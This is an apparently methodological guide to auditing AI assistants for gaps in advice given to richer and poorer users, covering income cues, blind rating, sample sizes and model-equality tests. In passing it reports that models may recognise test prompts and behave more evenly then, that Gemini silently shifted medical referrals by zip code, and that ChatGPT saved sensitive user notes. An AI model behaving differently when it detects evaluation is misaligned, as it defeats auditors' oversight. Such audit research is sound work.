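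Forcing a model to choose makes weak associations look strong. A model that only slightly favours one neighbourhood may still choose it nearly every time, particularly at the low temperature of 0.1 that the researchers used. In ordinary use, ChatGPT tends to answer such questions with a long list of considerations rather than a single choice. The large number of queries also makes the link with income look more precise than it is. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) says that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank favourably, but Kerche and colleagues did not calculate how closely the rankings follow income, and they describe their reading of the maps as interpretive.

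The study also used questions about places rather than questions a resident might ask. A model that ranks the South Bronx low for beauty might still give a tenant there excellent advice about a deposit. The rankings are more useful for planning an audit, because they suggest which neighbourhoods are likely to affect a model's answers.

### Choosing cues for an income audit

An income audit should use several cues to the user's income. In a question about a withheld deposit, a tester could state an income and the share of it that goes to rent, mention a job, or include a postcode, with a richer and a poorer version of each. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them, instead of a single average.

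Auditors should also send the same request with no income cue. If the richer user gets a full draft letter 80 per cent of the time and the poorer user 60 per cent, auditors can't tell from the gap alone which cue changed the response. A rate of 80 per cent without a cue would suggest that the poorer cue makes the advice worse, while 60 per cent would suggest that the richer cue improves it.

A request without a cue is shorter than the others, and extra text can affect the answer regardless of its content. Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Adding any cue made the models agree with the forum's verdict less often, by up to seven percentage points. The tester therefore also needs a neutral cue of about the same length, such as a statement that the user is writing on a phone.

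Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, show one way to build longer cues. They built conversations for users of high and low socioeconomic status, among other groups, and compared them with conversations intended as neutral, about bread, water and watching films. Even these were not entirely neutral, because measurements of the internal activity of two of the three models suggested that those models came to represent the user as a child. Using two or three neutral cues would show how much the choice of neutral cue matters.

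The conclusion should name the income cues that were tested. If a model gives worse advice when a prompt includes a poorer postcode, the tester can say that it responds to those postcodes. If stated incomes and jobs have the same effect, the tester can add that it responds to income. A test that used only postcodes gives little evidence about how the model treats the many poorer users who never type one.

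## Rating answers blind, and telling a worse answer from a suitable one

Street auditors could usually see what kind of neighbourhood they were grading. An auditor comparing AI answers to apparently richer and poorer users can hide the users' incomes from the raters, but raters who know nothing about a user can't tell whether the advice suits that person.

### How much raters exaggerate when they know the group

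The best measurements come from clinical trials in which one assessor knows which treatment each patient received and another assesses the same patients without knowing. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

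The researchers calculated an odds ratio for each kind of assessor by dividing the odds that the new treatment failed by the odds of failure in the control group. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' ratio (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36 per cent. If blinded assessors found a modest benefit, with a ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically have found a large one, with a ratio of about 0.51.

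In the typical trial, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 per cent of patients, and changing the verdict on only about 3 per cent would have removed the bias. The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, 35 per cent fewer among treated patients and 18 per cent fewer among controls. An auditor who checks only how often raters agree could easily miss this kind of bias.

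*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such studies, found an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations for outcomes measured on a scale. In the Chilean experiment, the helpfulness gap in job advice between high- and low-status names was 0.26. If raters of AI answers were as biased as the medical assessors, their expectations alone could produce a gap nearly that large.

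Other evidence suggests that blinding matters less. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), including Hróbjartsson, compared trials that used blinded assessors with separate trials of similar treatments that used unblinded ones. Across 46 groups of trials with subjective outcomes, they found no average exaggeration of treatment effects in the unblinded trials (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18).

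Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients tests the effect of blinding more directly than comparing separate trials, which also differ in their patients, methods and outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reviews both kinds of evidence. It reports moderate confidence in the same-patient comparisons, which suggest that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, and low confidence in the comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

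An auditor can't correct unblinded grades by subtracting 36 per cent, because the bias varied greatly in size, and even in direction, among the 21 trials. Doctors usually hope that a new treatment works, whereas raters of AI answers could lean either way. One rater might expect poorer users to get bad answers and mark those answers down, while another might grade them generously to compensate.

### Hiding the user's income from the raters

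The auditor first removes the cue from each answer. Abeliuk and colleagues replaced names with the marker "[PERSONA]" and told their human raters to ignore it. The auditor then shuffles the answers from both groups into one random order. Raters who see the two answers to a paired request side by side can spot smaller differences, but they are more likely to work out what the audit is testing.

Raters also need a written scale. On the Chilean scale for helpfulness, a 5 meant concrete steps with no important gaps, and a 1 meant generic or incomplete advice that the user couldn't act on directly. Raters were told not to favour longer answers, and not to share their scores until everyone had finished. Several people should grade each answer so that the auditor can measure how much they agree.

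After grading, the raters guess whether each answer went to a richer or a poorer user, and note what prompted each guess. If half the answers went to each group, a rater with no information will be right about half the time. Over 200 answers, such a rater would rarely be right more than 57 per cent of the time.

Medical researchers have also checked blinding by asking assessors to guess which group each participant was in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a review, describes a pilot trial in which these guesses were significantly associated with the real groups, possibly because participants' remarks gave the group away. All 18 studies with assessor-rated outcomes in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reported that the assessors were blind, but five didn't explain how they kept them blind.

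A high rate of correct guesses doesn't necessarily mean that the blinding failed. Raters may have noticed a detail that revealed the user's group, such as a reference to a payment plan. Or they may have assumed that the worst answers went to poorer users and been right, in which case their guesses reflect the gap that the audit is meant to measure. The raters' notes help to distinguish these explanations. The auditor shouldn't drop the answers that raters identified correctly just because they did so, since those may be the ones that income changed most.

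How much auditors must hide from raters depends on the cue. Gemini's answers in Wong's zip-code test never mentioned the patient's location, so there was no zip code to remove. A stated income is harder to hide. Suppose a tenant says she earns $1,900 a month and asks how to recover her deposit. The assistant replies, "Since money is tight, you may not want to pay a lawyer. You can file in small claims court yourself and ask the clerk to waive the fee."

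An auditor could delete "Since money is tight" without changing the advice, but a rater would probably still guess that the tenant was poor. Deleting the mention of the fee waiver would hide her income better, but it would also remove the most useful part of the answer, and perhaps the only part that a richer tenant's answer lacked.

The auditor should therefore mask the words that repeat the cue, leave the advice alone, and report how often raters guessed the user's group correctly. In both groups, the same neutral marker should replace any mention of the user's circumstances, such as "as an airline pilot". If only the poorer users' answers contained markers, raters would soon learn what they meant. The number of markers in each group is also worth reporting because it shows how often the assistant mentioned the user's circumstances.

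Specific questions, like those on a street checklist, can reduce bias when blinding is imperfect. An auditor could ask "Does the answer give the deadline for returning a deposit?" instead of "How helpful is the answer?" The medical evidence for this is weak. In the review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the exaggeration was larger for the most subjective outcomes, but the difference could have been due to chance.

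### People, machine judges and word counts

People can recognise good advice in forms that the auditor didn't anticipate, but they often disagree about it. To check their machine judges, Abeliuk and colleagues had 198 answers from GPT-4o mini rated by three people each. There were five raters in total, four of whom had co-written the study. The table shows the correlations between the scores.

| Measure | Two human raters, average | Machine judge and the average human score |
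|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.307 | 0.557 |
| Helpfulness | 0.147 | 0.423 |

The machine judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another. This is partly because averaging three ratings removes some of each person's random variation. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable such an average is:

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between two of them. For helpfulness, the reliability of three raters is about 0.34. The square root of that, 0.58, is roughly the highest correlation we could expect between even a perfect judge and the human average. For technicality, the limit is about 0.76. Each machine judge reached nearly three-quarters of its limit, so the lower figure for helpfulness seems to come mostly from disagreement among the human raters.

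By the same formula, an auditor would need about 14 raters per answer to raise the reliability of the helpfulness score to 0.7. Asking raters more specific questions might reduce that number. The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If they all overrated long answers, their scores would agree more but still be wrong.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had people look for bias in answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. On a large collection of deliberately provocative questions, physicians and experts in health equity reported bias at similar rates (14.1 and 12.6 per cent of ratings). On a smaller set that mixed ordinary and provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of their ratings and the health equity experts in 22.0 per cent.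 An income audit should therefore report the grades separately for each type of rater, and it would make sense to include people on low incomes.

Machine judges cost far less. In the Chilean study, about 3,700 helpfulness ratings cost about $20. But the correlations in the table probably overstate how closely the judges match human scores, because the researchers tried several models and reported whichever matched best. They also checked the judges only on GPT-4o mini's answers, so it is unknown how well the judges grade the other models' answers.

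A machine judge may also have the same biases as the model it grades. Removing the user's name stops it from affecting the scores directly, but the judge could still prefer the style of answer that high-status users tend to receive. A consistent preference like this is more serious than random scoring errors, which make a real gap in quality harder to detect, because it can produce a gap in scores where the answers are equally good.

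Word counts, like the keyword search for cordial emails, avoid these disagreements. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, used this method to audit career advice from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote 30 requests and began each one with the user's age, gender and nationality, in eight combinations. They did not include income. Both models answered every request, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found no difference between users.

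The researchers then counted hedges, using a list of 18 expressions such as "might", "perhaps" and "it depends". GPT-4 hedged more with young US-born men, averaging 0.73, than with older US-born women, averaging 0.40. The paper defines these figures as hedges per 100 words, but all the published averages are multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be if they were hedges per answer, averaged over 30 answers for each group. In that case, GPT-4 used about 22 hedges in its answers to the young men and 12 in its answers to the older women.

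That is a difference of ten words across 60 answers, and chance may explain it. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models, which makes 224 tests. About 11 of those would pass the usual one-in-twenty threshold even if identity had no effect. The researchers didn't correct for this and describe their findings as exploratory.

Even a reliable difference in hedging would not show which answer was better. "You might qualify for housing assistance" is more accurate than "You qualify" if the assistant doesn't know the applicant's income. In advice about a pay rise, "You could perhaps consider raising the subject" is less useful than a figure and a date. A word list counts both as hedges. This list also includes "may" and ignores capitalisation, so it would count the month of May as a hedge.

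Hedging can affect whether a person trusts and follows advice. A higher count of hedges in answers to poorer users would be a good reason to read a sample of the answers and check whether the caution was justified.

### When a different answer may be right

An assistant can have good reasons to give richer and poorer users different answers. Wong considers this possibility for Gemini, which sent headache patients from poorer zip codes to the emergency room more often. Advice to see a specialist next week may be useless to an American patient without insurance or a regular doctor, whereas emergency departments must by law treat people whether or not they can pay. Doctors routinely consider such circumstances when they plan a patient's care after discharge. If Gemini was doing this too, giving everyone the same referral could serve poorer patients worse.

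Wong nevertheless finds the behaviour hard to defend. A zip code describes a population, and many people in the South Bronx have insurance and a doctor. Gemini also never mentioned the adjustment, so patients couldn't correct a false assumption, as they could with a doctor who explained the reason for a referral. They had asked for an assessment of their symptoms, but the one they got also depended on where they lived. The symptoms needed urgent evaluation in anyone, so poorer patients' difficulty getting appointments can't justify sending fewer richer patients to the emergency room.

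The last objection is decisive for this headache, but it wouldn't apply to a sore knee. The objection about zip codes no longer holds when a patient says, "I'm uninsured," because the model is then responding to a fact about that person. The lack of explanation is a problem in every case and the easiest to fix. An assistant could tell everybody, "If you can't see a doctor within two days, go to the emergency room." Richer and poorer patients could each apply that advice to their own situation. Wong's main measure had no category for an answer like this, because the model had to name one action.

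Developers face the same difficulty when they try to remove a gap. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that making answers equal for everyone could remove useful adaptation, and that current methods can't distinguish this adaptation from differences caused by a user's status.

Blind raters can prefer the worse answer to a question about money. Suppose two people ask an assistant what to do with a spare $1,000. One mentions earning $150,000 a year, and the other mentions earning $24,000 and spending half of it on rent. One answer explains how to open a retirement account, recommends a low-cost fund and estimates what the money could be worth in 30 years. A shorter answer recommends keeping the money in a savings account for emergencies.

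Blind raters using the Chilean scale would probably give the retirement answer a higher score, because its steps are more detailed and complete. But suppose the lower-paid user has no other savings and her car soon needs an $800 repair. If she followed the savings advice, she can pay for the repair and have $200 left. If she followed the retirement advice, she may have to borrow the $800 on a credit card. At 25 per cent interest, taking a year to repay it would cost her about $200, while a 7 per cent return on the $1,000 would earn her $70.

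A blind audit could be wrong in two ways. If the assistant recommended the retirement account to the richer user and the savings account to the poorer one, the blind scores would show worse service for the poorer user, although both got suitable advice. If it recommended the retirement account to both, the scores would show no gap, although the advice was bad for the poorer user.

### Rating each answer with and without the user's situation

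In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a grade can change when the judge is told who is asking. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money without personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as low income, debt, isolation or chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

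The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with a high-vulnerability profile. For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on money questions. For the least vulnerable users, the answers scored between 5 and 6.

The drop must come from the information given to the judge, since the answers were identical. It's less clear that the lower scores were accurate. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the judge's scores against human ratings, and a judge that marks down any advice when given a list of hardships would produce the same pattern. The profiles also combined income with health and other circumstances, so the two-point drop isn't an effect of poverty alone.

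An income audit could use human raters as well as a machine judge and collect two ratings of each answer. Blind raters would see the request and the answer with the cue removed. A separate group of informed raters would also see a short description of a user. The auditor should choose at random whether to describe the richer or the poorer user, regardless of which one received the answer. Informed raters would then know the situation they were judging for, but not which user had received the answer.

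In the savings example, informed raters would see the retirement answer sometimes with the $150,000 salary and sometimes with the $24,000 one. If they scored it 6 for the first user and 3 for the second, the auditor would learn that the advice suits the first user but not the second. To compare what the two users received, the auditor would use the scores each answer got when shown with its actual recipient's description. The table shows how to interpret the two ratings together.

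| Blind raters | Informed raters | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer user's answer is worse | Poorer user's answer is worse | The assistant served the poorer user worse |
| Poorer user's answer is worse | No difference | The assistant adapted its answer suitably, or the informed raters applied a lower standard to the poorer user |
| No difference | Poorer user's answer is worse | The assistant gave similar answers where the users needed different ones |

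The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Informed raters may approve of a simpler physics explanation for a poor student, even though income is no evidence of what that student already understands. Pfohl and colleagues ask raters whether the ideal answers to two paired questions should differ before asking how the actual answers differ. An auditor could have a separate panel decide in advance, for every request, whether the ideal answers should differ. If the panel decides that income is irrelevant to the physics question, but informed raters still score the simpler explanation higher for the poorer student, the raters are probably applying a stereotype.

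The auditor also has to decide how much the informed raters should know. If the aim is to judge how well the assistant used its information, they should see only what the assistant saw. With a fuller description of the person, they can judge how well the answer serves that person, but they may fault the assistant for ignoring facts that nobody had mentioned.

Supplying some of those facts may not be enough. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five details about the user to each question. They tried the details professionals considered most relevant to safe advice and those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set fully closed the gap between the blind and informed scores.

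## How many probes are needed, and what to randomise

Once auditors have chosen their cues and grading scheme, they have to decide which requests to send and how many answers to collect. They have no ready-made list of requests to sample from, so they first have to build one.

### Where to find requests

The most complete lists are the companies' own records, which outsiders can't use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had a newer model write the next reply in real conversations, to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average when they used recent ChatGPT conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Public logs can therefore support rough estimates, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour in that study,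 which did not include income gaps.

WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared these users with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By late summer 2024, requests to generate text made up 55 per cent of WildChat conversations but only 12 per cent of Copilot ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat contains too many heavy users and too much automated traffic to represent ordinary use. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that more than 200,000 WildChat transcripts probably came from a single automated agent. An auditor would have to remove such near-duplicates before drawing a random sample.

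Other public collections contain conversations that people chose to share through a link. *ShareChat* (2025) warns that these users probably pick conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, so many conversations about debt or illness may be missing. Over 70 per cent of its conversations are with ChatGPT and less than 1 per cent are with Claude.

Surveys can link requests to a person's social position. *The AI Gap* collected the last ten requests that people had made to a chatbot. The first round reached mostly people who considered themselves middle class, so a second round added 380 from the lower and upper groups, much as street auditors stratify by income. All the participants were native English speakers on a website for paid surveys. They could leave out anything embarrassing, and a single request doesn't show the conversation that led up to it.

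Donated chat histories keep the whole conversation. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India, all paid volunteers. In the American sample, 52 per cent lived in households with incomes under $50,000, compared with 30 per cent of the population. An auditor can correct for this income imbalance by weighting, but not for the difference between people who will sell their chat history and people who won't. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, has the same limitation.

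Researchers can also write the requests themselves, as Tonneau and colleagues did, and so include every fact that should affect the answer. But these requests don't show how often people ask such questions, and models may recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of those from standard tests as tests, and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Many of the standard tests were exam questions and coding tasks, so a plain question about a deposit might be harder to recognise as a test. If a model treats users more evenly when it recognises a test, the audit will understate the gap.

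A reasonable compromise is to draw equal numbers of requests from the donated histories of richer and poorer people, and send every request with both cues. The auditor could weight the topics using OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which gives the mix of topics on personal ChatGPT accounts. The data break usage down by region, age and whether a first name is typically masculine or feminine, but not by income. Some real requests will already contain income cues. For example, a question about paying a nanny can't plausibly come from someone on $24,000 a year. The auditor has to edit or drop such requests, and should report how many were dropped.

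### What to assign at random

| What to randomise | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Question | The auditor picks questions where a gap seems likely, or unlikely |
| Cue | One unusual postcode, job or name represents a whole income group |
| Time of day | Richer probes go out at quiet hours and poorer ones at busy hours |
| Account | One account's settings or history look like an effect of income |
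| Order | The first probe affects the reply to the second, or raters become stricter as they work |

Every question is sent with both a richer and a poorer cue, so the auditor randomises which postcode or job represents each group. The two probes in a pair should be sent close together, in random order, with the pairs spread over different hours and days. An auditor who sent all the richer probes one week and all the poorer ones the next could mistake a change in the assistant for an income gap. Williams and colleagues found that rates of a typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this.

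If memory is off, each account can send cues that suggest a richer user with some questions and a poorer user with others. If memory is on, the assistant may remember an earlier cue, so the auditor has to assign each account to only one kind of cue and needs several accounts for each kind.

### How many answers to one question

Suppose raters check whether each answer gives the deadline for returning a deposit. The number of answers needed in each group is:

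*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of answers that give the deadline in the two groups. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at one in twenty, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

If the true rates are 70 and 65 per cent, the term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375 and the squared gap is 0.0025. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 answers per group. For rates of 75.1 and 63.7 per cent, as in Wong's zip-code experiment with Gemini, it gives about 250 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

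Wong's 900 answers per group were more than enough to detect a gap of 11.4 points, but with 150 answers per zip code, a test comparing any two zip codes would have had slightly less than a 60 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size.

### Why repeating one question is not enough

The formula assumes that the auditor cares only about the question tested. Wong used one description of symptoms, so even a million more answers would not show what Gemini does with a sore knee. An auditor who wants to know the average gap across a pool of questions has to allow for differences between them:

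variance of the average gap = *τ²*/*K* + *v*/(*Kn*)

*K* is the number of questions, and *n* is the number of times the auditor sends each one with each cue. *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true gaps across questions. It is large if, for example, the poorer user does 15 points worse on leases but 5 points better on headaches. *v* is the sum of the two groups' answer variances, *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same division between variance from the choice of questions and variance from the model's random choices, only the second of which shrinks with more repeats.

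The following example uses assumed values of 10 points for *τ* and 0.4375 for *v*, which is the value of *v* for rates of 70 and 65 per cent. With 40 questions and 35 repeats, the first term is 0.01 ÷ 40 = 0.00025 and the second is 0.4375 ÷ 1,400 = 0.00031. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 2.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives the smallest gap the audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, about 6.6 points.

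The table shows other ways to divide the same 1,400 answers per group.

| Questions | Repeats per cue | Standard error (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 10.2 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 140 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 35 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 140 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

With one question, the error stays at about 10 points no matter how many times the auditor repeats it. The auditor might not notice, because the usual calculation for 1,400 answers per group gives an error of 1.8 points, which is correct for that question but not for the whole pool of questions. The figures for ten questions are also slightly optimistic, because ten gaps give only a rough estimate of *τ*.

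With 40 questions and 35 repeats, the error would be 1.8 points if *τ* were 3 points and 3.6 points if *τ* were 20. An auditor should therefore estimate *τ* in a pilot before fixing the budget.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of repetition by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on about 80 per cent of the problems, so repeats added little information. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23 per cent. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

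That advice doesn't transfer directly to an income audit. Zhou and colleagues measured average scores, which depend heavily on how hard each problem is. In a paired audit, both groups get the same questions, so much of the difficulty cancels out and chance differences between answers matter more. Their formula for the best number of repeats, adapted to gaps, is:

*n* = √(*v*/*τ²* × cost of a new question ÷ cost of one more repeat)

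With the assumed values, the best number of repeats per question is about seven if a new question costs the same as one more repeat. It rises to 35 if a new question costs about 28 times as much, which is possible if a lawyer has to write an answer key for each question.

New questions also have to be different enough to count. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school maths problems generated from templates, in which only details such as names and numbers change. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The standard correction multiplies the variance by:

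design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of problems per template and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. For the maths problems, *ρ* was about 0.74, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. In Qiu's data the simple formula understated the increase in the standard deviation by 13 to 21 per cent, because it didn't account for the templates coming from a small, fixed set. A version that accounted for this, using a pilot on 15 other questions, predicted the increase almost exactly.

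Tonneau and colleagues made 4,440 health questions by combining 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to see a doctor. If these variants were as alike as Qiu's maths problems, they would provide about as much information as 250 unrelated questions. The true number could be higher, because *ρ* varies widely. Qiu found a typical value of only 0.03 for software tasks from the same project.

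The same reasoning applies to cues. A test with one rich and one poor postcode measures only the gap between those two places, however many questions it uses.

### The noise check

Before trusting a gap, auditors should run the whole procedure on two groups with the same cue. Any difference between them must come from chance or from a fault in the method. A study of how Google's results vary by location included this check by sending every search twice from the same place.

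The two groups need their own accounts, sending times and raters' sheets, because the check can't detect differences between accounts if the auditor only splits a finished set of answers at random. A sound test will raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of checks, so a single one doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If 20 checks out of 100 find a gap, the auditor has probably treated related answers as independent.

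Passing the noise check doesn't show that the audit used enough questions. The auditor with one question and 1,400 repeats would pass easily, because two groups with the same cue have the same true rate on every question. That makes *τ* zero in the check, even if it is large in the audit.

A stricter check compares different postcodes with similar incomes. In Wong's experiment, Gemini's emergency referral rate for the six rich zip codes ranged from 58 to 72 per cent. With 150 answers per zip code, chance would typically produce a range of about 10 points, so the 14-point range is only weak evidence that the rich zip codes differed from one another. With a larger sample, this check would show how much a postcode affects the answer for reasons unrelated to income.

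### Testing whether two accounts reach the same model

If a richer and a poorer account give different answers, one of them may simply be using a weaker model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two access points serve the same model. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, collecting about ten answers to each, and measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. The distance between access points A and B is:

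distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If access points A and B serve the same model, answers from A should resemble answers from B as much as they resemble other answers from A, and the distance should be near zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how large a distance chance can produce. If only 1 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the two access points probably behave differently.

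In simulations, the test typically had a 77 per cent chance of detecting that a provider had compressed or watermarked a model. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served models that differed from the versions Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. The test was weaker at distinguishing closely related models, which two plans from one company may well use. It detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 about 75 per cent of the time.

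Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices identifies them. With 250 requests, the test clearly separated 16 recent models, including closely related ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The requests cost at most five cents for the models whose costs the researchers estimated.

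An income auditor could send such prompts from a free and a paid account, with no income cue and with memory off. Miao and colleagues found that a persona or extra background text could produce a positive result even when the model was the same. For GPT-6 Sol, every change of this kind produced one every time. A positive result therefore shows that the two accounts behave differently, but not that they use different models. If the accounts match with memory off and differ with it on, stored information is the likely cause. The auditor also has to spread out the requests, because 250 in a row could use up a free account's allowance and trigger a switch to a weaker model.

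### Many outcomes, and gaps too small to matter

An audit that grades each answer on 20 measures needs a stricter threshold for each measure. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. Gao and colleagues used it for the services they tested with three sets of prompts. The stricter threshold raises 1.96 to 3.02 in the sample-size formula, so detecting a difference between 70 and 65 per cent takes about 2,600 answers per group instead of 1,370.

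Choosing one main outcome in advance avoids this problem. The auditor can still report the other 19 as leads to test later. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before checking their forecasts for GPT-5.4. One was that their method would beat the simple assumption that misbehaviour rates stay the same, but the data did not support this hypothesis. The method did give the closer estimate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. If they had chosen their test afterwards, they could have presented that as the main result.

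Auditors also need to decide beforehand how small a gap must be to count as unimportant. If the audit with 40 questions measures a gap of exactly zero, with a standard error of 2.4 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to +4.6 points, so poorer users' answers could still be 4 points worse. Finding no significant gap would therefore not show that the assistant treats both groups alike.

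To claim that any gap is smaller than 3 points, the auditor needs the whole interval to lie between −3 and +3. Under the same assumptions, if there is no gap, this takes about 260 questions with 35 repeats each for an 80 per cent chance of success. Showing that any gap is this small therefore takes far more data than detecting a large one.

### Dating and repeating the audit

Any result applies to a particular model on particular dates. Wong's June 2026 paper tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September, Miao and colleagues were working with GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A published audit should give the exact model names, the settings and the dates of collection.

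A repeat audit can reuse the old questions or draw new ones. With 40 new questions, the estimated change in the gap would have an error of about 3.4 points under the earlier assumptions. Reusing the old questions could reduce the error to 2.5 points, because differences between questions cancel out if every question's true gap stays the same or shifts by the same amount. But a company may have trained its model on questions published with the first audit. Auditors can keep half of the questions private and replace some of them each time.

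Gao and colleagues' test can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. The test costs little, so an auditor could run it every week and repeat the full audit when the answers change.

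## Audits through real accounts and live products

Most experiments with income cues test a model that has no memory of the user, so they miss the effect of anything a product has stored. If a tenant told ChatGPT last month that she was behind on her rent, that fact may affect its advice today, even if her new question doesn't mention money.

Researchers can test a live product by recruiting volunteers who use their own accounts, opening accounts for simulated users, or working inside a company with its records of real chats. The main studies so far did not compare richer and poorer users, but they show how an income audit could work and what could go wrong.

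### What ChatGPT saves about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The researchers collected chat histories from 80 regular users, 65 of whom had such notes. ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the notes without being asked. The researchers identified users' requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few.

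The notes contained economic details about 62 per cent of participants. One gave a strong cue to income by recording that the user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of financial constraints and limited access to doctors. The notes also contained health details about 35 per cent of participants, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the notes and agreed with human checkers only 74 per cent of the time on average.

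Most of the notes ChatGPT saved were faithful to what users had said. A machine judge rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased and 14 per cent as logical inferences. It found little or no support for the other 9 per cent, but some of those probably came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't access. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved a note that the user liked Nirvana.

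Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stored in its saved notes, but not how those notes changed its answers. ChatGPT's memory can now use other sources as well.

### What a model may assume about a user

Models can add much more when they write about a person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. The models then completed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing the person's apartment. A machine judge checked 143,616 claims in the answers against the three facts. It found that 35 to 49 per cent of claims went beyond the evidence, depending on the model. On average, 31 per cent of all claims were inventions and about 10 per cent were stereotypes.

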